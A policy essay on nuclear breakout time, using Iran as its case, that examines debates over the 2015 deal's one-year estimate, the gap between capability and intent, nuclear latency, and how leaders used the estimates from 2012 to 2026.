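Iran could have reversed much of this, but not all, by shipping uranium abroad and putting machines back into storage. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials judged that even if Iran had returned to compliance with the deal, its breakout time would have stayed below one year, because it had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, explained that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout. The same limits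 would therefore have resulted in a shorter breakout time in 2022 than in 2016.

### A year or three months?

In June 2015 Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that the Iran nuclear deal would produce a breakout time of about three months rather than a year. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, Kuperman accepted that one year was about right under the official assumptions, but he thought those assumptions were too optimistic about the centrifuges Iran could use, the uranium it would start from and the amount it would need.

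Kuperman understood the official estimate to leave out the roughly 14,000 centrifuges that Iran would keep in storage. He expected Iran to bring some of them back within months, beginning with about 1,000 of a newer and more efficient type. In the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, Graham Allison and Gary Samore had replied to his original article that the machines would be under constant surveillance, that inspectors would immediately catch any attempt to bring them back, and that Iran would need weeks or even months to reassemble and repair them. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* adds that Iran was unlikely to reinstall the whole reserve quickly, since during its fastest expansion it had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in one year and about 6,000 in the next.

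This answers the claim that Iran could use all its machines, but Kuperman's argument required only some of them. Allison and Samore had also conceded that reassembly might take no more than weeks or months. They are right about detection, but that doesn't weaken Kuperman's argument, because he was describing an open dash, in which the state expects others to notice. Early detection gives governments more of the breakout time in which to act, but it doesn't lengthen the breakout time itself.

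The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank that opposed the terms under negotiation, had raised a similar worry a few months earlier. Negotiators planned to disable the surplus centrifuges without destroying them. The only precedent was North Korea, which had reversed many such measures faster than expected. Analysts who looked for a method that would delay Iran by more than six months could not find one, even in theory. Brookings answered that destroying the machines would be worse, because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and a large legal centrifuge industry would make illegal work harder to spot.

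Kuperman feared that Iran could enlarge its starting stock by keeping enriched uranium in solid form and turning it back into gas within weeks. Allison and Samore said the deal would make Iran dilute such material or send it abroad, but Kuperman pointed out that Iran had refused. The final text, concluded in July 2015, largely met his objection by applying the 300-kilogram cap to gas "or the equivalent in other chemical forms".

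The dispute over how much uranium a bomb would need was harder to resolve. Kuperman maintained that Iran could build a weapon with considerably less than a significant quantity, and that nobody, including the IAEA, had ever called that quantity a minimum. Allison and Samore replied that most experts expected a first bomb to take more material. Brookings considered Kuperman's argument on this point his best, but doubted that a government risking so much on its first weapon would try to save uranium. Kuperman was right that the significant quantity is not a minimum, but his critics may still have been right about what Iran would do, since the two sides disagree about how skilled and cautious a bomb-maker to assume. The same disagreement arose when the IAEA chose the quantity. Some of the writers also quote the number loosely. Allison and Samore, for example, apply the 25 kilograms to all of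 the enriched uranium, whereas the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in it.

A published breakout time is not necessarily the shortest possible one, although people often describe breakout estimates as worst cases. The estimates usually do assume that the centrifuges will run well, and the International Crisis Group complained that they leave out the technical failures that had plagued Iran's programme for a decade. But an estimate can also assume that Iran would use fewer centrifuges than it actually might, which was Kuperman's complaint about the official figure. Intelligence agencies also differ in how cautious they want to be. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes differences between American and Israeli assessments of the June 2025 strikes to the two countries' doctrines, assumptions and tolerance for risk.

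### Material is not yet a weapon

Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, though many people take it to mean the time needed to build one. Once Iran had the material, it would still have to turn it from gas into metal, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. The International Crisis Group estimated that this would take a further 6 to 18 months. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran could have had enough material in six months but would have needed about two years for a bomb. Just before the strikes of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to produce the material and build a weapon, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The material alone would have taken less than a week.

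A state can work on the device while its centrifuges are running, so the time to a complete weapon isn't necessarily the sum of the two periods. When the nuclear deal was concluded, American agencies estimated that Iran would need a year for the weapon work and assumed that it would do this in parallel with enrichment. They therefore estimated about one year for a complete weapon, the same as the breakout time under the deal. Estimates of the weapon work are also rougher than estimates of breakout time. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that the weapon work would take about a year. Eleven months later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran could produce a weapon in several months, and did not explain his assumptions.

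Critics on both sides of the debate over the deal also asked why any government would break out to build only one bomb. The Foreign Policy Research Institute distinguished "nominal" breakout time, which covers material for one weapon, from "effective" breakout time, which covers enough material for a state to be reasonably sure of having a usable weapon. A state that has never tested a bomb would probably want to test one and have at least one left, and it might need to allow for a failed test. Brookings, on the other side of the debate, similarly argued that a country with a single crude device invites attack and cannot retaliate if the attack succeeds.

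Kuperman replied that a state could benefit from uncertainty. Iran could announce after three months that it had a weapon, and other governments couldn't rule it out. That seems a risky plan for Iran, but it shows that the end point isn't arbitrary, because from then on nobody could confidently say that the state was unarmed.

The difference between nominal and effective breakout time also depends on the size of the uranium stock. Under the deal, Iran would have needed far longer to make material for several weapons than for one. By June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, it could have produced enough for one within days and for up to ten within weeks. The difference had shrunk to almost nothing, at least for the uranium.

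### Would Iran use the plants that inspectors watch?

The most serious objection to breakout time is that it measures a route that a state wanting a bomb would avoid. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, argued that states instead "sneak out" by producing weapons material at secret sites. He counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their non-proliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear activities that they were obliged to report, and none had openly seized declared material.

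Iran had built both of its main enrichment plants in secret. Natanz became public in August 2002, and Iran declared Fordow in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal it. Acton concluded that the United States should make concessions on the number of centrifuges in return for better means of finding secret plants. He suggested letting inspectors take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place, interview scientists without minders, and monitor some of the non-nuclear materials that enrichment requires.

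Acton's history is persuasive, but it doesn't show that limits on declared plants are useless. States may have avoided those plants because inspectors were watching them. Acton says as much when he calls Iran's preference for secrecy rational. If a state could produce a weapon's worth of uranium at a declared plant before anyone could respond, it would have less reason to take on the cost and risk of a secret one.

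The two problems also overlap. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that a country running many centrifuges legally would find it easier to build more in secret and to disguise illicit purchases. Brookings made a similar argument against letting Iran keep a centrifuge factory, though the two institutions drew opposite conclusions about the deal. A smaller declared programme lengthens breakout time and makes a secret one harder to hide.

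The 2015 framework also addressed sneak-out. It gave inspectors continuous surveillance of uranium mills for 25 years and of centrifuge parts production for 20, and access to suspicious sites anywhere in the country. The one-year figure reflects none of these measures, so anyone who judged the deal by breakout time alone would have missed a large part of it. American and IAEA officials said they could detect a breakout at either declared or secret plants, but they published no comparable estimate of how long a sneak-out would take.

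Even if Iran broke out openly, it might not do so at the site the estimate assumes. The deal concentrated enrichment at Natanz, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute considered too exposed to air strikes to be useful in a breakout. The institute expected Iran to use Fordow instead, deep underground, where production would be slower but harder to stop. The most dangerous period would then be the time Iran took to get Fordow running again, which depends on factors such as staff training and is very hard to estimate. Under the framework, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or keep fissile material at Fordow for 15 years, and to remove almost two-thirds of the site's centrifuges. But the site stayed open, as the institute had predicted.

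The institute had three other complaints about how the one-year figure would hold up:

- **Undeclared machines.** Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, had said that Iran might have thousands of newer centrifuges, or parts for them, outside its declared plants. Surveillance of the factories would cover future production but could not establish what Iran had already made.
- **The cap on stock.** Iran would have to keep giving up uranium as it produced it. If it stopped, its breakout time would shorten before other governments could be sure that a breakout had begun. Inspectors would see the stock growing, but governments might hesitate to go to war over a failure to act.
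- **A cap on output.** Negotiators had discussed letting Iran keep more centrifuges but run them at lower output, which it could quickly have reversed. The framework relied instead on taking machines out of service, which is slower to undo.

### How long do governments need?

Supporters of the measure answer most of these objections well by pointing out that breakout time was meant to help governments plan a response, not to predict how Iran would get a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept had also helped quantify American negotiating goals and structure the talks on enrichment. Negotiators could compare combinations of centrifuges and uranium by how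 much time each would leave.

Stopping the estimate at the material is also practical. Producing the material is arguably the hardest and most expensive step, and it takes place in plants where inspectors can count machines and weigh uranium. Work on the weapon itself is easier to hide, and outsiders have no similar way to measure its progress. An estimate of the time to a finished bomb would describe the danger better, but it would depend much more on guesses about work that outsiders cannot see. Governments that waited for signs of that work might also find that the material had already been moved out of their reach.

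Critics questioned whether a year was the right amount of time. The International Crisis Group thought it hardly mattered whether Iran's breakout time was 6, 12 or 24 months, because the United States could launch air strikes within days. It also noted that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran racing for a bomb, though that has more to do with intent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute likewise thought a few weeks would be enough for air strikes. It doubted that diplomacy could stop a government that had already begun to race for a bomb, and suggested that Iran might fear a prompt attack more than a year of negotiations.

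Others thought a year might be too short. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, a 2015 article reposted by the research centre Derasat, Michael Hayden, Heinonen and Ray Takeyh described what would have to happen after a suspected violation. The United States would need to persuade the other parties to the deal, including Russia and China, that Iran had broken it. The UN Security Council would then have to agree on a text before new sanctions could begin to affect Iran's economy.

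These critics had different responses in mind. The difference between three months and a year matters little for an air strike, while even a year may be too short for sanctions to work. A longer breakout time is most useful to governments that want to try something else before they use force. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, argued that a short breakout time would leave military action as the only available response. That is the best reason for wanting a year, but it holds only if governments notice the breakout early and agree on what they have seen.

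### After the strikes of June 2025

Nobody outside Iran can now make a well-founded breakout estimate from public information. In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) left a breakout estimate out of its analysis of the IAEA's reports for the first time in more than 15 years. It judged that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, and that Iran had no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants. Any estimate would have required speculating about centrifuges that might have survived elsewhere.

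The most recent published American assessment estimates how long Iran would need to build a complete weapon. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald in May 2026, intelligence agencies believed this would take about nine months to a year. They had reached that estimate after the June 2025 strikes and had not changed it after two months of renewed war in 2026. It is comparable to their estimate of three to six months from before the strikes. Comparing it with Blinken's one or two weeks, which covered only producing the fissile material, would greatly exaggerate what the bombing achieved.

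Even this estimate rests on inputs that nobody has been able to check, including the unaccounted-for stock of highly enriched uranium. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors can't confirm that either. Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Although Iran has declared the plant, inspectors could no more detect a breakout there than at a secret site.

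Before the strikes, Iran's breakout time was close to zero, but inspectors had regular access to its declared plants and would probably have noticed a breakout attempt quickly. Iran may well need longer now, but governments could learn of an attempt much later than before.

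## Whether the ability to build a weapon shows an intention to build one

A breakout estimate describes what a state could do, and some governments have treated that ability as the danger in itself. They argue that others should act once a state is able to build a bomb, without waiting for evidence that it has decided to. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Producing the nuclear material is the hardest step towards a weapon.
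2. The steps that remain are quick, and outsiders can hardly see them.
3. A government that doesn't want a bomb today could change its mind overnight.
4. Other governments must therefore draw the line at capability, because they may be unable to detect or stop anything that comes later.

The claim about material is the easiest to accept. The political scientist Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium. But material may be becoming less of an obstacle. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton's 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that centrifuges have made material much easier to obtain, and enrichment plants much easier to hide, than governments assumed when they negotiated the NPT. Even if material is the hardest step,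 the others may still be difficult.

### Two red lines for Iran

*Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) examines the assumptions behind two "red lines", the points at which leaders said they would use force. President Obama said the United States would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and many American politicians wanted to stop Iran earlier, at a "nuclear weapons capability". Commentators widely took "capability" to mean having one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, even without evidence that Iran was ready to turn it into a bomb.

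Hymans and Gratias argued that the earlier line equates a significant quantity with a bomb, which makes sense only if Iran could do without a nuclear test. If Iran trusted untested weapons, it could go from material to an arsenal without anyone noticing. Obama's line depended on Iran testing a device before relying on it. Other governments would probably notice a test, because American intelligence was watching for preparations and a worldwide network of sensors can detect the explosion. How close Iran was to a bomb was therefore partly a political question about whether its leaders would rather acquire one secretly or show it off.

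The historical record suggests that states usually test nuclear weapons before putting them into service. By Hymans and Gratias's count, ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, and only Israel almost certainly put them into service without testing. Scholars often count South Africa and Pakistan as exceptions too. For South Africa, Hymans and Gratias cite circumstantial evidence of a secret test in 1979. For Pakistan, they cite former president Pervez Musharraf, who said the country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. A leading Pakistani physicist recalled that the country had needed those tests to validate its design. If both countries are still counted as exceptions, there are three in ten cases, and the pattern is much weaker.

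Many analysts expected Iran to copy Israel, but Hymans and Gratias found that the conditions behind Israel's policy were missing in Iran:

- **Domestic politics.** Israelis felt deep unease about the bomb after the Holocaust, and strong state institutions kept officials quiet. Iran's rival factions competed to take credit for the nuclear programme.
- **The United States.** Washington tolerated Israel's undeclared weapons under a 1969 understanding. It would hardly do the same for an enemy.
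- **The region.** Israel had no nuclear-armed neighbour to deter. Iran faces Israel and borders Pakistan, so it would have more reason to prove that its weapons work.
- **Technical skill.** Israel had excellent scientists and, reportedly, data from French tests. Iran's technical record was poor, and its leaders would want proof.

Secrecy also wouldn't end the existing sanctions on Iran, because Iran couldn't show that it has no weapons while refusing to say whether it has any.

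To see how Iran treats new weapons in practice, the two authors counted 35 flight tests of its medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012. About half seemed to serve technical purposes, a quarter fell around national or religious holidays, and a quarter came shortly before international nuclear talks. Iran kept testing after the UN Security Council banned such launches in 2010. Israel, by contrast, had deployed ballistic missiles for nearly twenty years before it first tested one from its own territory.

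Hymans and Gratias concluded that Iran was very unlikely to build an untested arsenal, and that many estimates of its time to a bomb were too short. They thought that acquiring a significant quantity would be a major event, but that Obama's red line was easier to defend than Netanyahu's. They did not endorse Obama's policy as a whole or the use of red lines.

The comparison with Israel is the stronger part of the argument. Missile launches are a weaker guide, because a state might launch missiles freely and still hesitate to test a bomb. A nuclear explosion would have far more serious consequences for Iran's government, since it would remove any doubt that Iran had broken the NPT.

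### How hard the last steps are

North Korea's history is a warning against assuming that a state with enough material for a weapon will quickly build one. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations believed North Korea had built one or two weapons by the early 1990s, because they estimated that it had enough plutonium. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, largely failed. North Korea did eventually become a nuclear-armed state, but much later than the plutonium estimates had suggested.

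After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq launched a crash effort to make a single bomb within months from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied. Hymans reports that the effort made almost no progress because of technical problems, even though Iraq did not have to enrich the uranium from scratch.

Hymans blames such failures mostly on organisation. He counts 17 projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. The early ones all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten later ones, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2013, and those took about 17 years on average. If technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have gone faster, since many of the original secrets had become public.

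Hymans's explanation is that most of the later projects took place in states where a dominant leader could easily overrule experts. Leaders who badly wanted a bomb interfered more, rewarded loyalty over competence and wore down the scientists' motivation. He counts China as support for this explanation, even though it tested a device only nine years after starting under Mao, because the general in charge protected his scientists from political interference.

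These figures cover whole projects, from the political commitment to the first weapon, so much of the delay may have come before a state had any material. They show that governments that decide to build a bomb often never build one, but they don't show how long the last steps take. North Korea and Iraq are better evidence of that, though they are only two cases. Published American estimates of Iran's remaining weapon work range from several months to about a year, which also suggests that "quick" is an exaggeration. Iran had already worked on parts of the problem, and the Arms Control Association judged that it would probably succeed in building a weapon once it had the material.

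Politics can also keep a state from taking the last steps toward a weapon. Japan has separated thousands of significant quantities of plutonium, yet it remains firmly a state without nuclear weapons. Hymans and Gratias attribute this to the many institutions that could block a sudden decision to use the plutonium for weapons.

### The difficulty of checking

Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, gave the best reply to Hymans and Gratias, who quote him. If Iran's policy was to go to the threshold without assembling a weapon, Gates asked, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" He did not know how anyone could verify this. On this view, acquiring the material is the last step that outsiders can track reliably. Once a state has enough material for a weapon, other governments can no longer be confident that it is unarmed, however difficult the remaining work is.

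Hymans and Gratias answered that outsiders did find out about Israel's arsenal, and that a government would have to be extraordinarily reckless to launch a surprise attack with weapons it had never tested. Both points are reasonable, but they don't fully meet the objection. As Kuperman argued about a single bomb, a state can benefit merely from its enemies' uncertainty. Governments also have to consider both how likely an error is and how bad it would be. Even if Iran had only a small chance of building an untested arsenal unnoticed, a cautious government might want to act before Iran could do so.

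Waiting for a test can also mean acting too late, because a successful test shows that a state can already make a working device. To prevent a weapon, governments would have to notice the preparations and act on them. Levite and Dalton give two examples of the problems with relying on tests or preparations for them. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site, before it had produced highly enriched uranium. They pressed it to stop, but it went on to build a handful of weapons in secret. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not begin making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s.

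A test is therefore good evidence that a state has mastered the technology, but it comes too late to be a useful trigger for prevention. This is the strongest argument for drawing the line earlier, though it doesn't show that the line should be at one significant quantity. Governments could also look for work on the weapon itself, or for signs that a state was moving its material out of inspectors' reach.

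### What American intelligence said about Iran

Iran is a useful test of how closely intentions follow capability, because American agencies published judgements on both for almost two decades. According to the Arms Control Association, they concluded in 2007 that Iran was technically able to build a bomb but had not made the political decision to do so. In 2012 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that Iran weighed costs and benefits in its nuclear decisions, which gave other countries a chance to influence them. He told Congress in February 2016 that Iran faced no "insurmountable technical barriers", but that nothing indicated it intended to pursue nuclear weapons.

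The agencies kept to this view as Iran's programme grew. According to USIP's *2024 U.S. Intelligence Report on Iran* (2024), they reported in March 2024 that Iran used the programme to gain leverage in negotiations and respond to pressure. But another 2024 assessment, quoted by the Washington think tank FDD (2025), found that Iran's actions had put it in a better position to produce a nuclear device if it chose to.

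In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, repeated to the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Gandhi's *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard* reports that she also called Iran's uranium stockpile its largest ever and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. People inside the regime were discussing nuclear weapons more. By then Iran's breakout time had fallen to perhaps a week or less, but US intelligence agencies still had not found that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

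That is good evidence that a state can come very close to having weapons material and stop there, at least for several years. It is weaker evidence about what Iran's leaders privately wanted. Intelligence agencies can miss a decision, and Levite and Dalton warn that there may be no formal decision. Leaders may decide tacitly to avoid a backlash, technical work may advance before anyone orders it, and officials have reason to deceive both outsiders and one another. We also don't know what Iran would have done next, because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

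Official accounts became harder to follow after the bombing. Gabbard said in written testimony in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort since the strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). She left this out when she spoke to senators, saying instead that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that she later acknowledged that the written remarks reflected the agencies' assessment.

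Senator Jon Ossoff then asked whether the agencies had found an "imminent nuclear threat", as the White House had claimed when it explained the new war. Gabbard answered that Iran had kept its intention to rebuild and expand its enrichment, and that only the president could decide what was imminent (Office of Sen. Ossoff, *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*). A state may want to enrich uranium for several reasons, so an intention to enrich is not necessarily an intention to build a bomb, and neither intention shows that an attack is near.

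### Whether intentions can change overnight

Intentions can change, for example when a new leader takes power. In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* relayed a New York Times report that American agencies believed Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was more interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon than his father and predecessor had been. That does not mean he had decided to acquire one. But the reported change came after the strikes had reduced Iran's capability, so interest seems to have grown as capability fell.

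Those who want to draw the line at capability can fairly cite this as support, because if restraint depended on one man's views, nobody should have counted on it to last. Hymans and Gratias made a similar point about the elder Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, which they thought he would overturn if he wanted a bomb.

However, governments that attack a state's nuclear capability in case its intentions change may themselves cause that change. Hymans traces Iraq's secret weapons project to Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor that he does not think was a genuine proliferation threat. Scientists angry about the attack responded enthusiastically when Saddam Hussein ordered a bomb. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude from the attacks of 2025 and 2026 that stopping short of a weapon had left them vulnerable, especially when they compare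 themselves with North Korea.

### What a state gains by stopping short

A state may also want the capability for its own sake. Researchers say a state has nuclear latency when it has the technology to build nuclear weapons but has not built any. If latency brings rewards, a government could keep expanding its programme for years without meaning to finish a bomb.

There is some historical evidence for such rewards. According to Levite and Dalton, Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s helped it obtain civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection. Italy drew American attention to its plans for a joint weapon with France and Germany, and eventually joined NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. A state can also warn its enemies that it will build a bomb if they attack it or build one themselves. Saudi leaders have said they would build one if Iran did.

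Political scientists disagree about how well this works in general. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark's 2017 article *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* compares countries statistically and finds limited benefits and real burdens. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2024 book *Influence without Arms* is more optimistic. It combines data on which countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants with historical cases, and finds that latency can deter enemies and bring influence without weapons, mainly when a state shows restraint and doesn't appear to be racing to build a bomb.

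In his 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*, Tristan Volpe used case studies of states that bargained with stronger powers. He found that leverage is greatest at a middling level of capability, where a state has enough to credibly threaten to build a bomb but not so much that it can no longer credibly promise to stop.

These findings are partly compatible, since an average across many countries can hide a benefit that appears only under certain conditions. The statistics are also hard to interpret, because countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants tend to differ from others in wealth, industry and alliances. Case studies can show how a particular bargain came about, but researchers have to choose the cases, and successful bargains usually leave a clearer record than ignored threats.

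Iran fits Volpe's account fairly well. Its programme helped bring about the 2015 deal, but ten years later Iran was so close to having weapons material that its assurances had little effect on Israel or the United States. Few states have chosen to stay that close. Levite and Dalton list 21 countries that explored nuclear weapons but never had them, and most of those that considered even a threshold capability gave up the idea. Some settled for a security guarantee, while others may have judged that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

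### Judging how close a state is

Levite and Dalton try to distinguish states that merely have advanced nuclear technology from those deliberately keeping a bomb within reach. They use "latency" more narrowly than most researchers do, to mean capabilities that a state builds up without planning a weapon. A state is "hedging" if it deliberately creates the option to build a weapon but doesn't build one. A threshold state is one that could acquire at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. American agencies gave the same range for Iran just before the 2025 strikes.

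They propose to look at five things:

- nuclear material
- the design and construction of a device
- missiles or other means of delivery
- the military arrangements for keeping and using weapons
- the strategy that connects them

Levite and Dalton warn that estimates based only on the material, as most are, can be very misleading. A state may have plenty of material but no usable device, or it may be advanced in everything except the material.

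To judge what a programme is for, analysts would add three questions to the IAEA's usual checks on whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. They would ask whether each activity suits its stated civilian purpose, whether the activities together resemble a known route to a weapon, and whether the programme has the normal features of a peaceful one, such as proper safety and liability arrangements.

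This is better than judging a state by one significant quantity, but it still involves guesswork. Scientists inside a programme may promise their leaders too much, as Iraq's did, and foreign experts may rely on their own countries' decades-old experience. No international body has a standing mandate to investigate work on warheads and delivery systems. Levite and Dalton also define a threshold state partly by its intention to reach the threshold without going further, at least immediately, so an analyst who uses their definition has to judge what the leaders want before classifying the country.

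### Three claims that people confuse

People who argue about capability and intent often confuse different claims. A state can be able to build a nuclear weapon without intending to, as Japan's plutonium stockpile shows. Critics of breakout estimates are right to insist on this, but some of them write as if it also meant that capability is no evidence of intent, which is false.

A capability is stronger evidence of intent if a state with no interest in weapons would be unlikely to have it. Many countries run reactors or make reactor fuel, so these activities reveal little. Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60%, and it had no good civilian reason to. That makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but Iran could have wanted a bomb, the option of building one later, or something to trade for sanctions relief. Evidence of work on the device itself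 would be more informative.

People who want to draw the line at capability sometimes claim instead that intent does not matter. The IAEA plans routine inspections on this basis, which is sensible because an unnecessary inspection does little harm.

An unnecessary war does great harm, and few people consistently hold that the ability to build a weapon is enough to justify force. Hardly anyone proposes to bomb Japan, although it has had far more weapons-usable material than Iran. People who say Iran's capability alone justifies force are also relying on a judgement about what its leaders want, and they should have to defend that judgement with evidence.

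## How governments used breakout estimates

Between 2012 and 2026, leaders cited estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb in support of a military ultimatum, a nuclear deal, withdrawal from that deal and two wars. Iranian officials also cited how close Iran was as a reason to leave it alone.

A breakout estimate may guide a leader's decision, or a leader who has already decided may use it to persuade others. One test is whether a large change in the estimate changed the decision, as it should have if the decision depended on the estimate. Another is whether the leader had taken a position before the estimate existed. Records of private discussions would be better evidence than either, but governments have published few of them.

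### Netanyahu's line and Obama's

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that only a clear red line could stop Iran peacefully. He compared enriched uranium to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse, according to the official transcript, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (Israel's Prime Minister's Office, 2012). He said Iran needed many years and very big plants to enrich the uranium, but could make the detonator in a year or less, in a classroom-sized workshop that foreign intelligence might never find. He wanted the line drawn at enrichment because the enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations that other countries could definitely see and credibly target.

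Netanyahu divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages. He said Iran had finished the first stage and would finish the second by the following spring or summer. After that, he said, it would need a few months, or possibly a few weeks, to get enough uranium for its first bomb. He drew his line across a cartoon of a bomb, just before the end of the second stage.

Netanyahu's forecast for 2013 was therefore about medium-enriched uranium. But ABC News presented it as a forecast of finished weapons in the headline of Goldman's *Iran Could Have Nukes by Next Summer, Netanyahu Warns U.N* (2012).

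In March 2012, President Obama told AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group, that he would use force if necessary to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, and that he did not intend merely to contain a nuclear-armed Iran. He also complained of "too much loose talk of war" (White House, *President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference*, 2012). In September, his press secretary, Jay Carney, told reporters that the United States had "eyes into the program" and would know if Iran made a breakout move (The Washington Times, 2012).

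In an hour-long telephone call with Obama about two weeks before the UN speech, Netanyahu proposed that the United States strike Iran if its stock of 20% enriched uranium reached a set size. Obama declined. According to Daily Alert's *Obama Rebuffs Netanyahu on Setting Limits on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2012), an American official said the president needed "decision-making room". PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012) gives two further reasons. A published limit would commit the United States to war at a time of Iran's choosing, and Iran would know that it could safely go right up to the limit.

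Obama's and Netanyahu's positions were closer than they sounded, because both men were trying to identify the last moment at which they could still stop Iran. In a presidential debate that October, Obama said American intelligence had a sense of when Iran would reach "breakout capacity", which he described as the point after which the United States could no longer intervene in time. The news agency JTA noted that this resembled the position of his opponent, Mitt Romney, who wanted to deny Iran a weapons "capability". Netanyahu thought the last moment would come when Iran finished medium enrichment. American officials thought they could still detect and stop Iran after that, and the United States probably could wait longer, since it had far more military power than Israel.

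It is hard to say whether Netanyahu's red line influenced Iran. Israel did not attack in 2013, and Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% in January 2014 under the interim agreement. Sanctions and negotiations explain that halt at least as well as the red line does.

The evidence about Israel's own decisions is better. By October 2023 Iran had a stock of 60% enriched uranium and was within weeks of having enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, well past the line on the cartoon. Netanyahu was prime minister again, yet Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants for another 20 months. The line had been a way to put pressure on Washington and Tehran, and it did not determine when Israel would attack.

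### One year as a goal and a selling point

The negotiators' goal of a one-year breakout time came partly from bargaining. In April 2014 John Kerry, then secretary of state, suggested to a Senate committee that the administration would seek a breakout time of more than a year but might settle for six to twelve months. He said it was then two months. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014), which reports this testimony, calls the measure "arbitrary and highly political". That fairly describes how officials chose the goal, since nobody had shown that 12 months was enough and 11 was too few. The goal still had practical consequences. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, wrote that a breakout time of about that length would mean cutting Iran's 19,000 centrifuges to a few thousand.

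Some supporters of a deal thought breakout time was getting too much attention. Heeley and Gard (2014), in *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on “Breakout” Alone*, observed that people in Washington rarely judged a possible deal by anything else. They wanted to judge the whole agreement, including its monitoring, its treatment of Iran's past military work and its relation to earlier Security Council resolutions. The talks had just missed their July deadline, and the two sides were still far apart on centrifuges. Heeley and Gard feared that insisting on a one-year breakout time could wreck an agreement that would be worth having with a shorter one.

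Heeley and Gard also doubted that the United States needed a year to respond. Inspectors could already make snap visits and watch Iran's plants by video, and a final deal would let them visit any suspicious site. Heeley and Gard argued that with this access, the United States would learn of a move towards a bomb almost at once, and that the Pentagon could respond within weeks if it had planned in advance.

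The estimate of the response time is reasonable for air strikes but not for sanctions. The confidence about detection is less convincing, because inspectors can visit a suspicious site only after someone has found it.

The agreement itself contained a great deal of monitoring, but the breakout goal dominated the public argument. In May 2015 the Washington Institute (2015), an American think tank, found that debate about what made a good deal had focused mainly on keeping Iran a year or more from breakout. The International Crisis Group likewise complained that Congress paid disproportionate attention to the number of centrifuges.

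A one-year breakout time was central to President Obama's presentation of the Iran nuclear framework on 2 April 2015. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Framework*, he said that breakout would take at least a year for the next decade, even if Iran broke the rules, compared with two or three months at the time. This slightly overstated the one-year estimate, which covered only declared plants. For secret plants, Obama promised inspections but gave no breakout time.

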